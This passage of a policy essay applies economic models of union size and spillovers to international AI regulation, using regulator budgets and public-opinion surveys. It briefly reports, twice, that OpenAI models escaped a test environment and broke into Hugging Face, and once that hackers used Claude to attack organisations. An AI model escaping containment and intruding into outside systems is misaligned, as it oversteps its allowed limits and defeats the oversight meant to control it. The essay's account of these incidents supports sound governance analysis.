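This reading assumes that strictness can be measured on a single scale. That is reasonable for the length of a testing period, but not for the political content of chatbots, where China and the United States want different kinds of rules, not just different levels of strictness.

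It also adds up the safety that countries produce. If nineteen countries test models carefully and a twentieth does not, all of them get nearly full protection under the formula, even though a dangerous model from the twentieth could harm everyone. Where that is the main risk, protection depends more on the laxest country than on the sum, and a union that leaves out one important country is worth much less than the formula implies.

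In the model, one member's strict rules are always good for the other members, and only members receive these spillovers. In reality, a strict American rule might keep a useful medical AI system from patients in Kenya, and safer AI systems would also protect people in countries that never joined.

Some of the other simplifications are easier to fix. A country with frontier developers loses more from a month's delay, but a country that loses twice as much behaves like one with half the α. *The Political Economy of International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro 2001), an earlier version of the article, accordingly lets countries differ in their economies as well as their preferences.

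We can also add a fixed cost back into the model. Suppose every regime needs a testing laboratory, which costs 0.1 per person in a country acting alone. If three members split the cost, each would save about 0.07 per person. That would be enough for the lax country in the table to join at β = 0.15, where it otherwise loses 0.02. Savings from scale and spillovers therefore both favor a union, and together they can be enough to form one when neither would be alone.

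### Why members turn applicants away

Members of an existing union may vote on whom to admit. A new member brings more spillovers, which every current member likes, but it may also change which country is the median. Under Proposition 2, a majority will admit a single applicant only if the median would not move too far.

Suppose the three countries have formed a union with β = 0.25, and two very strict countries, each with a value of 3, apply together. Admitting them would make the strict member, at 2, the new median and raise the common level from 1 to 2. The old median country would lose about 0.02, since the extra spillovers would almost make up for the stricter rule. The lax country would lose 0.51 if it stayed, and would be better off leaving. The old median and lax countries would therefore vote against admission and outvote the strict member, even though the strict member and the two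 applicants would each gain more than those two would lose together.

If instead one applicant had a value of 3 and the other 0.5, the median would not change and every member would vote yes. Alesina and colleagues note that, for this reason, members always welcome two applicants on opposite sides of the median. The members of an AI regime might therefore be more willing to admit a strict and a lax country together than to admit either one first.

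Requiring a larger majority makes entry harder. Under unanimity, the member whose preferences are farthest from the applicant's, on the other side of the median, decides. One solution is to admit countries without giving them a vote. Alesina and colleagues give Russia's entry into NATO as an example, but Russia never joined; it received a seat on a joint council in 2002. Large countries would also be hard to persuade to join without a vote, and a global AI regime would need several of them.

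### Promising to centralise only a few policies

In Proposition 3, Alesina and colleagues extend the model to several policies with spillovers of different strengths and compare two constitutions. Under the first, the union makes no prior commitment about its powers and ends up setting every policy at the level the median country prefers. Under the second, members vote first on which policies to share and cannot add others later. The second constitution produces a union at least as large as the first does and centralises no more policies. A majority of that union's members prefer the second constitution.

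Suppose the three countries might share rules on dangerous models, with β = 0.25, and rules on labelling AI-generated images, with β = 0.05. The strengths are invented. The gains and losses from sharing each are:

| Policy | Lax country | Median country | Strict country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Labelling | −0.11 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Both | −0.06 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

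If the union will set both policies, the lax country stays out. If the countries vote first on which policies to share, the lax and strict countries reject common labelling rules by two to one, and all three join. The median country would prefer to share every policy, because it always gets the policy it wants. Other countries can foresee this, so an open-ended union deters them even if it starts with few shared policies.

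The 2001 working paper describes the result as a trade-off between enlarging a union and deepening it. The evidence from Europe is mixed. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that many countries had recently applied to join the EU despite its broad agenda, but they also point to the EU's declining popularity and the difficulty of agreeing on a constitution. Their model leaves out trade and subsidies, which gave the applicants other reasons to join.

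For AI, the result suggests that a treaty limited to the most dangerous capabilities would attract more countries than one that also covered labelling, copyright and bias. The narrower treaty would have to be hard to amend, because countries would have little reason to trust a short list if a simple majority could extend it later.

### Minimum standards and the temptation to set them low

A rigid union is only one way to share a policy. Ideally, each country would have its own policy level, adjusted for its effects on the others. But members could misreport their α, just as regions can exaggerate their discontent to win compensation. Alesina and colleagues therefore consider simpler arrangements that apply the same procedure to everyone.

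The most familiar is the minimum standard, which they call a federal mandate. The union sets a floor, and each country then decides what to add. According to Proposition 5, members vote for a floor below the level that a rigid union would have chosen. Only countries that want more than the median country go beyond the floor, yet some of them may still end up worse off than in the rigid union.

The reason is that the median country expects the strict country to make up part of any shortfall. In the three-country example with β = 0.25, the strict country adds to its own rules until its total protection, including spillovers, reaches 2. If members lower the floor by 0.1, everyone's protection from the common rules falls by 0.15, and the strict country tightens its own rules by 0.15 to compensate. About 0.04 of this spills over to the median country, which therefore saves 0.1 in costs and loses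 about 0.11 in protection, rather than the 0.15 it would lose in a rigid union. Alesina and colleagues call this "free riding by voting".

They also study a second arrangement, which they call subsidiarity. Members choose their own policies first, and the union then votes on an amount that every member must add. Their formulas give the following results for the three countries, with gains measured against each country acting alone:

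| Arrangement | Common level | Strict country's own total | Lax country's gain | Median country's gain | Strict country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid union | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum standard | 0.56 | 1.72 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Subsidiarity | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The strict country still gains from a union with a minimum standard, but less than from a rigid one. The other two countries prefer the minimum standard to either alternative. All three prefer subsidiarity to the rigid union. Under subsidiarity the strict country holds back, because it knows the union will respond to any extra effort by adding less. The median country can therefore rely on it less, and the common level falls only slightly. By Proposition 4, only the countries that value the policy most add anything of their own, and the common level is lower than in a rigid union.

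Flexible arrangements can also bring in more members. At β = 0.15, the lax country refuses to join a rigid union but would gain 0.17 from joining one with a minimum standard. A simple majority of existing members would always replace the rigid union with subsidiarity, but the strict countries could block the change if it required a larger majority.

If this reasoning carries over to AI, governments that expect the EU to keep stricter rules will vote for a global floor weaker than the uniform rule they would accept. Treaties are slow to negotiate and amend, so a global floor would probably stay in place while countries decided what to add, and that order produces the lower floor. The effect should be weaker where a strict country's extra rules do little for other countries. For example, a European ban on emotion recognition in offices does not protect workers in Brazil, so a Brazilian government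 would have no reason to rely on it.

### Subsidies and smaller groups

A union can also let its members choose how much to spend and offer them a matching grant, which adds a fixed fraction to whatever each country spends. The best fraction is β(N − 1), the total benefit that each unit of one country's spending brings to the others. With three members and β = 0.25, the fraction is one half, so a country that spends 2 million on a testing laboratory would receive another million. Each country pays a tax based on what the other members spend, so it cannot lower its own tax by spending less.

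If the subsidy covers the right fraction of spending, every country does what is best for the union as a whole, and nobody needs to know how much each one values the policy. But members also vote on the fraction, and by Proposition 6 they choose the right one only if the median country spends the same as the average. If most countries spent little on AI safety and a few spent a great deal, the median country would pay more in tax than it received and would vote for a smaller subsidy. Grants also work better for laboratories and staff than for prohibitions, which have no budget to match.

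The last arrangement is enhanced cooperation, in which some members share a policy and the others opt out. The EU has done this with the euro and common border controls. Alesina and colleagues find that it produces a union at least as large as either constitution with several policies. Countries with extreme preferences like it because they can stay out of policies that don't suit them. It may hurt the median country, because otherwise every member would have followed the rules that country wanted.

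## What does a larger jurisdiction save when it regulates AI?

For AI rules, the fixed cost k in the 1997 model could include the cost of running a competent regulator, the cost to companies of complying with each separate rulebook, and the cost of hiring the few people who can test a frontier model. Public budgets give a fair idea of what the regulator costs, but the other two costs are harder to measure.

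### The price of a competent regulator

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The annual figures here exclude that money.

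The administration recently renamed the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 2026 budget is $11 million, and the president has asked Congress for $28 million for 2027, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a commissioner's reply to the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's budget at €46.5 million ($55 million), but this figure is older and may not correspond to a single year.

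| Body | Population | Budget | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 70 million | $89 million | $1.27 |
| CAISSI (US) | 340 million | $11 million | $0.03 |
| EU AI Office | 450 million | $55 million | $0.12 |

The two larger jurisdictions pay much less per person, but only part of that saving comes from their size. The American government spends about an eighth as much as the British government, so it also buys less testing. To isolate the effect of population, we need to compare the cost of the same service in each jurisdiction.

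IFP (the Institute for Progress), a think tank that wants Congress to give the American center more money, has estimated such a price. A limited version that ran basic tests would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. IFP has a reason to aim high, but its larger figure is close to what the UK already spends. Most of this cost doesn't depend on population, since a model needs the same tests whether 5 million or 500 million people will use it. Spreading it over different populations gives:

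| Population | Limited regulator, per person | Fully equipped regulator, per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (roughly Antigua and Barbuda) | $260 | $840 |
| 5.4 million (Ireland) | $4.81 | $15.56 |
| 70 million (UK) | $0.37 | $1.20 |
| 450 million (EU) | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| 8 billion (world) | $0.003 | $0.01 |

Most of the saving comes from the first increases in a jurisdiction's size. A country of 5 million that shared a fully equipped regulator with a bloc of 100 million would get 95 percent of the saving it could get by sharing one with the whole world.

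The Irish row is hypothetical. Ireland appointed a chairwoman and board for its own AI Office in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026), and the October budget included money for it (Kitson, *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption*, 2026). But that office coordinates how Ireland applies EU rules, which is a much smaller job than testing frontier models. Even the smaller job has gone slowly across the EU. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 members had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

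### Why larger populations have more rules

A small jurisdiction can also respond to a high fixed cost by not regulating. Mulligan and Shleifer (2005) model this choice in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*. Suppose a rule costs $1 million a year to write and administer, and is worth 50 cents a year to each resident after all other costs. The rule is then worth having only in a jurisdiction of at least 2 million people. In their model, smaller jurisdictions leave the matter to courts and private agreements, while larger ones regulate more activities, including more unusual ones.

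Mulligan and Shleifer tested this by measuring the length of 37 American states' statutes. A state with twice the population of another had about 24 percent more law. Illinois, with twice as many people as Indiana, had 40 percent more, including a Peephole Installation Act and five times as much text on animal fighting. The relationship held after they controlled for income, land area and the number of lawyers. Diversity didn't seem to explain it, since neither income inequality nor racial composition predicted the amount of law.

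Their evidence from countries is weaker. Countries with twice the population had about 7 percent more procedures for starting a business. Employment law had no statistically significant relationship with population, and the relationship between population and military conscription disappeared in a smaller sample of countries. The length of a statute book is also a poor measure of the quality of its rules. The results support the idea that regulation has fixed costs, but they can't be used to estimate those costs for AI.

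The relevant size in the model is the number of people a rule affects, which can differ from the total population. In 1910, Wyoming had the second-smallest population of the 48 states but ranked 29th in number of miners, so it had more reason than other small states to adopt a compensation law for injured workers. Similarly, a small country with many AI companies might find it worthwhile to regulate them closely.

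### Obeying several rulebooks

Companies also pay a fixed cost to comply with each rulebook, however few customers it covers. On 24 August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these requests, titled "Simple request for information", were not that simple. If twenty regulators sent similar requests with slightly different questions, a company would have to repeat part of the work for each one.

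Whoever estimates this cost may have an interest in the result. Companies, which hold most of the records, benefit from a high estimate. So do firms that sell compliance services (Mätzler founded one), while regulators benefit from a low estimate. The estimate should cover only the extra cost of the second and later rulebooks, since a company would have to comply with one rulebook even under a global regime.

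To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose six frontier developers each spend $20 million a year on every additional rulebook. Having twenty regimes instead of one would cost them $2.3 billion a year, or about 28 cents for every person in the world. Twenty fully equipped regulators would cost 21 cents per person. The duplicated cost to companies could therefore exceed the cost of the regulators themselves.

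Small countries would probably bear more than their share of this. If a company expects to earn 50 cents per resident and compliance costs $20 million, it will enter only markets of at least 40 million people. A country of 5 million with its own unusual rules might not get the product. It can avoid this by adopting rules that companies already follow.

### Too few experts

Staffing also limits what a regulator can do. In late July 2026, the European unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK's institute has almost three times as many technical staff, though the UK has less than a sixth of the EU's population. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the AI Office's compliance and safety units need at least 200 people between them. Transformer found that at least two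 of the office's staff have left for the British institute.

Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* reports that in less than three months the UK institute hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, while the EU AI Office still had no head of AI safety after more than 100 days. A large population makes it cheaper per person to pay experts well, but it doesn't ensure that a government will pay them well or hire quickly.

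For poorer countries, the problem is worse than the per-person figures suggest. Mulligan and Shleifer found that a state's income did not predict how much law it had. They suggest that richer places gain more from regulation but also have to pay their officials more, so the two effects may cancel out. But poorer countries seem unlikely to be able to hire AI testers at lower salaries, because testers can move to London or San Francisco, and a government that can't compete with salaries there will lose them. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) describes a shortage of skilled staff that emigration has made worse.

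One global laboratory would stop governments from bidding against each other for the same few hundred people. But if its staff missed a dangerous capability, nobody else would be likely to catch the mistake.

### What a small country can copy

A country can use published laws and test results without joining a larger jurisdiction. The argument so far is based on the assumption that a country has to join one to share its costs.

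American states copied one another's laws. Mulligan and Shleifer looked at when states began to license 37 occupations, such as real estate broker. In 1910 the ten smallest states had an average of 300,000 people and the ten largest had 4.6 million. The smallest typically began licensing only about five years after the largest, which was too soon for them to have grown to the same size. Mulligan and Shleifer conclude that the early states made regulation cheaper for those that followed. Copying may also help explain Rose's finding that small countries do about as well as large ones.

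A government can copy AI laws in the same way. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Antigua and Barbuda has been studying the EU's AI Act with the aim of passing a similar law, but warns that imported rules can fit local needs badly. However, a country that copies a law can leave out the parts it dislikes, which a member of a rigid union cannot do. Copying can therefore provide part of the saving from size with less of the heterogeneity cost.

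Tests are easier still to copy, because a chemistry question works the same way in every country. The British institute publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, a test of AI models' chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). IFP estimates that developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million a year, and that running the tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. A country would avoid much of the first cost by using tests developed elsewhere, and most of the second by reading the published results.

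Mutual recognition saves companies money as well. If ten countries each test a new model, at a cost of $1 million to the regulator and $1 million to the company, the total is $20 million. If one country tests the model and the other nine accept its result, the total is $2 million, the same as under a world regulator, and each country keeps its own law. The nine would need enough experts to judge whether the first country's tests were sound, but that takes far fewer people than running the tests. They would also have to want the same thing tested as the first country, which is more likely for biological weapons risks than for a chatbot's political answers.

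Both methods require other governments to keep doing the work and sharing it. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A union could require its members to publish, but a country that only copies other governments' work has no right to demand that they publish it.

### What it cannot copy

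Some of the most useful tests are the ones governments have most reason to keep secret. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent might itself help someone make one. Developers may also train their models on a test once it is public, which makes the results meaningless. Governments could share such tests with a few allies, but each recipient makes a leak more likely.

Access to unreleased models has the same problem. The UK's institute gets it because the companies cooperate, but they have little reason to do the same for 190 governments. Even the American agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, according to IFP.

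A small country can easily write the power to inspect into law, but the power is hard to use because a company can leave. Suppose the company from earlier, which has a turnover of €20 billion and which the Commission could fine up to €600 million, earns €10 a year from each resident. The fine is less than two months of its EU revenue, so it would probably pay and stay. If Ireland alone imposed the same fine, it would equal eleven years of Irish revenue, and the company would do better to leave. A larger jurisdiction therefore has more bargaining power, an advantage that is separate from the fixed cost k and continues to grow beyond 100 million people.

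Size doesn't guarantee success, though. India, with over 1.4 billion people, told companies to seek approval before launching new AI tools but withdrew the requirement after they objected, the Tony Blair Institute reports. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, according to 高. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. The UK's access, by contrast, suggests that a medium-sized country can partly make up for a smaller market with expertise that companies find useful.

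### If borders close

In Alesina and Spolaore's work, open trade makes it easier to be a small country. The same should apply to regulation, although this is an inference from a result about markets for goods. A small regulator can import most of what it needs as long as models, test results and experts cross borders freely. If governments restricted exports of AI systems or classified their test results, the small regulator would have to build its own laboratory, at a cost of about the $15.56 per person in the Irish row. It might also have fewer models to test.

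Some governments are already preparing for this. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the October spending by saying that the country cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to HM Treasury. A country of 70 million can afford a laboratory as insurance, but a country of 5 million would have more reason to join a bloc before it lost access.

### How many regulators the saving justifies

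We can now put a real figure for k into the formula for the best number of countries. A fully equipped regulator costs about one cent per person when the whole world shares it. The answer then depends on how much the average person would lose each year from living under a single set of AI rules:

| Average loss under one global regime | Best number of regimes | People in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 3 | 2.7 billion |
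| $1 | 10 | 800 million |
| $10 | 31 | 260 million |

These numbers are rough because the formula ignores spillovers, and they change with k. If copying cut the cost of each regime to a quarter, the best number of regimes would double. If each regime also cost companies $120 million a year, as in the invented example, the best number in the middle row would fall from ten to six.

For losses in this range, a few large blocs do better under the formula than either a world regulator or 190 national ones. But the sums are small. An AI accident that did $10 billion of damage would cost $1.25 per person worldwide, about six times the annual cost of twenty fully equipped regulators. If a global regime made such accidents even slightly rarer, the benefit could easily exceed what it saved on laboratories.

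## How much do countries differ in the AI rules they want?

The best number of regimes in the last table depended on how much the average person would lose under common AI rules. Nobody appears to have measured that loss in money, but surveys give a rough guide by showing which rules people in different countries prefer and how far apart those preferences are.

In an early comparison, Awad and colleagues used an online game in which players chose who would die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) reports about 40 million choices by people in 233 countries and territories. On average, players spared people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, which differed mainly in the strength of these preferences. Players in the Eastern cluster, which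 includes Japan and Indonesia, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the largely Latin American Southern cluster had a weaker preference for saving people over pets.

This is weak evidence about whole countries, because players found the game themselves and were mostly young, educated men. The game also forced them to choose between victims. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat everyone equally, most did. Some of the preferences that seemed to divide countries may therefore have come from the game's design.

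### Choosing between proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about regulation itself. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. A proposal combined one option from each row:

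| Feature | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | People's safety | Technological innovation |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

For example, someone might have to choose between safety rules that firms write for one country and innovation rules that governments write for many. Because the features vary independently, differences in who writes the rules and how many countries they cover roughly average out when we compare all the safety proposals with all the innovation proposals.

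People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps between government and firms and between international and national rules were about a quarter as large. These figures include many pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. They chose an international proposal over a national one only about 53 percent of the time.

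The preferences in each country were as follows:

| Country | Aim | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| US | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
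| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaning towards safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |

In the last column, the only two countries whose publics did not prefer international rules are the two leading AI powers, which is a difficulty for a global regime. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may want to protect their country's competitive position. But people in Germany, India and the UK preferred international rules, and those countries also rank in the world's top ten on the AI index Lundgren and Tallberg use. Seven countries are too few to settle whether the explanation is right.

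Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others. But respondents in China, a major military power, strongly preferred national rules for warfare too, unlike those in most of the other countries surveyed.

The samples came from online panels, which reach few people with little education. To correct for this in India, South Africa and the UK, the survey company counted some answers more than 16 times. About 39 percent of respondents also failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. The main results held without the corrections and among those who passed the test. The finding that people prefer international rules is less certain, because the preference was small and was stronger for the last of the three subjects they saw.

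### Support without a choice

Most other surveys let people support several options at once, and global rules look much more popular in them. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They found that 76 percent wanted international law to regulate AI, including at least 60 percent in every country, China among them. But 69 percent also wanted their own government or existing regulators to do it, and 65 percent wanted the industry to do it. Almost 90 percent of Germans in a poll reported in October 2026 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Umfrage*) called worldwide AI rules important. Neither result shows what people would give up to get such rules.

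The 47-country survey also suggests that countries differ less in how many people worry about AI's risks than in how many think the benefits outweigh them. The share with at least moderate concern about the risks ranged from 67 percent in China to 87 percent in Greece, while the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks ranged from 30 percent in Australia to 74 percent in Nigeria. Support for regulating AI at all ranged from 48 percent in India to 86 percent in Finland.

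Small changes in a survey question can change how people appear to feel about AI. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published a survey of 37 countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported more optimism than concern overall, though with a lot of worry in Western countries. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. Both can be right, but neither measures how strict people want the rules to be.

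### Disagreement inside countries

In the line model, where neighbours want similar things, dividing the world into seven equal countries cuts the average heterogeneity cost by 86 percent. But people within actual countries disagree about almost everything, and national regimes don't reduce the part of the cost that comes from this internal disagreement.

Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi (2017), in *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?*, measured cultural differences within and between 15 EU countries and Norway. They used survey answers about religion, sexual morality, gender roles, the role of the state and general attitudes such as trust, and calculated how far apart pairs of people were on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people of the same social and economic status were 0.52 apart on average if they came from the same country, and 0.58 apart if they came from different ones. The variation within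 countries was about ten times the variation between them. Europeans also differed from each other no more than Americans did.

Careless answers would exaggerate the variation within countries, but Alesina and his co-authors reply that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result. Their method can also detect bigger gaps, since it found that Turks differ much more from EU citizens than from each other.

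Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. National averages ran from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, but answers varied widely within each country, and the figures imply that only about 3 percent of the variation is between countries. Age can divide people more than nationality does. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found that 46 percent of Israelis under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15 percent of those aged 50 and over. That 31-point gap is larger than the gap between any two of the 25 countries in their survey.

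If opinions roughly follow a bell curve and the European ratio of ten to one applies, national rules would bring people only about 5 percent closer to the rule they want than one global rule would. If the average person loses $10 a year under the global rule, 190 national rules would save each person about 50 cents, while the 189 additional regulators, if fully equipped, would cost about $2. With the 3 percent figure for AI, national rules would bring people only about 1 percent closer. The earlier table was based on the assumption that borders could remove disagreement, so it probably overstated the best number of regimes.

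The calculation counts two people who both strongly agree that AI requires regulation as having the same preference, even though they may want completely different regulations. A survey about specific rules might show larger differences between countries.

### Who makes the rules

People may also object to a rule because of who wrote it. Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi found that Europeans with unusual values were only slightly more afraid of integration, and concluded that national identity was probably a bigger obstacle than values. In a comment published with the article, the economist Markus Brunnermeier wondered whether they were measuring the wrong thing. Mississippi and Massachusetts have very different values, but neither seriously considers leaving the United States, whereas Britain voted to leave the EU.

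Trust in AI regulators varies a lot. Across the countries that Poushter and colleagues surveyed, a median of 55 percent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent trusted the US and 27 percent trusted China. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among those who trusted China more than the US, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In another 2026 poll, which The Next Web covered, more than 75 percent of people considered it important that their data not leave the country.

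A global regime that looked American might therefore be unpopular in Malaysia, but a national regime does not guarantee trust either. Only 22 percent of Greeks trusted Greece to regulate AI. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans trusted their country to do so, compared with 36 percent of Democrats.

### Values, beliefs and interests

The model treats disagreement as a fixed distance. In practice, countries may want different AI rules because they have different values, different beliefs about what AI will do, or different economic interests. Evidence can change beliefs, and payments can compensate for conflicting interests.

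Suppose two countries of equal size are considering a compulsory safety test that would cost each resident $1 in delayed products. The test might prevent an accident that would cost each resident $1,000. People in the first country think it has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the accident, which makes it worth $5 to each of them. People in the second think the chance is 1 in 5,000, which makes it worth 20 cents. Only the first country wants the test, although both care equally about safety. If new research persuaded both that the chance was 1 in 500, the test would be worth $2 per person and both would want it.

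Suppose a third country of the same size is home to AI developers and would lose $3 per person from the delay. If its people also put the chance at 1 in 500, the test would leave each of them $1 worse off and everyone else $1 better off. All three countries would gain if the first two each paid the third 60 cents per resident. But the third country, like discontented regions, would have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

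Research and payments are less effective at resolving disagreements about values. Research cannot settle whether a chatbot should be allowed to mock a religion, and offering believers money to accept it would insult many of them.

Beliefs about AI seem to explain a good part of the disagreement. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences. This is a correlation, and people who already favour strict rules may describe AI as risky for that reason.

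Beliefs can also change quickly. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey repeated questions from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, in 17 countries. By the end of 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks had fallen from 50 to 41 percent on average. In Brazil it fell from 71 to 44 percent, which took Brazilians from 21 points above the average to 3. But more information does not always change opinion. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that opinion has barely moved since 2023, despite rapid progress in AI.

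Values change more slowly, and they don't necessarily converge. Between 1980 and 2009, Europeans became less religious and less traditional, but those in the north changed faster than those in the south. Europeans' values ended up slightly further apart even as their economies became more integrated.

The role of economic interest is harder to isolate. According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, excitement about AI tends to be highest in countries where people expect it to help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. But that expectation is a belief and could be wrong. In the seven-country experiment, people's occupations did not predict whether they wanted AI regulation, which suggests that worries about their own jobs are not the main cause of their views.

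### Publics and their governments

The 1997 model assumes that each country takes the position of its median voter, but governments may disagree about AI more than their publics do. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated support for all eight combinations of features in their experiment. The most popular was safety rules that governments develop internationally, and the least popular was innovation rules that firms develop nationally. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the first to the EU's AI Act and the second to the current American approach. Yet Americans preferred safety rules to innovation rules, and rules developed by governments to rules developed by firms.

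China has a different mismatch. Its government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Officials may see AI differently because of their social position. Among respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was about 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these, and the preference for government over firms was stronger. Companies may also have more influence on ministers than on voters, and ministers have more reason to worry about falling behind a rival.

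Public opinion may also be too weakly held to guide policy. In the 47-country survey, 83 percent of people did not know of any AI law or policy in their own country. Their answers could change once they were considering a real proposal with opponents and drawbacks.

If the surveys are roughly right, people in different countries want similar enough AI rules that many would lose little under a global regime their governments refuse to join. But whether countries sign on depends on how much their governments disagree about the rules.

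### How the subject changes the distance

Countries probably disagree little in their values about AI that could help someone kill thousands of people, since almost nobody wants such an attack and nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments can still disagree about how likely AI is to help an attacker and who should bear the cost of preventing it. None of the survey results above cover this risk. The closest survey evidence is about cybersecurity, which worried 85 percent of people in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey. In almost every country, the top concern was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact.

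On policing and the workplace, people in the conjoint experiment preferred safety about as strongly as they did on warfare, but only modestly preferred international rules. They had no clear preference between governments and firms on workplace rules, though Brazilians and South Africans leaned slightly towards firms. Local conditions probably matter more in these two areas than in warfare. Job loss was the top or joint top concern in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, but not in the other 42 countries.

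Countries will probably find rules on political and religious speech the hardest to agree on. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, surveyed 33 countries and found that average support for free speech ranged from 54 to 88 percent. People seem to agree more about AI. In an article for FIRE, an American free-speech group, the think tank's director reported that in every country, fewer than half of people supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag.

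This agreement would not lead to a common rule, because people presumably want to protect their own religion and flag. Pakistanis and Poles could answer the survey identically and still need chatbots that refuse different requests.

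## What changes when one country's AI rules affect people elsewhere?

A country's rule on whether chatbots may insult religion mostly affects its own residents, but a rule on models that can break into computers also affects people abroad. Such spillovers may be the strongest reason for a global regime, since a large bloc already gets nearly all the savings from size without one.

The 1997 model leaves out spillovers. In a 2004 survey, Alesina and colleagues include managing them among six benefits of size, because a large country can set one policy for regions whose choices affect each other. For example, European countries would overfish the sea if each made its own fishing rules. In a footnote, they add that for policies such as limiting global warming, "centralization at the world level might be justified". Whether the same is true of AI depends on which effects cross borders and how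 large they are.

### What crosses the border

The most direct spillover is harm from misuse or accidents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations around the world and had broken into a few. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and got into Hugging Face, which developers in many countries use. These two cases show that the harm can cross borders, but not how much of it a stricter American law would have prevented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks requires international cooperation on norms and enforcement.

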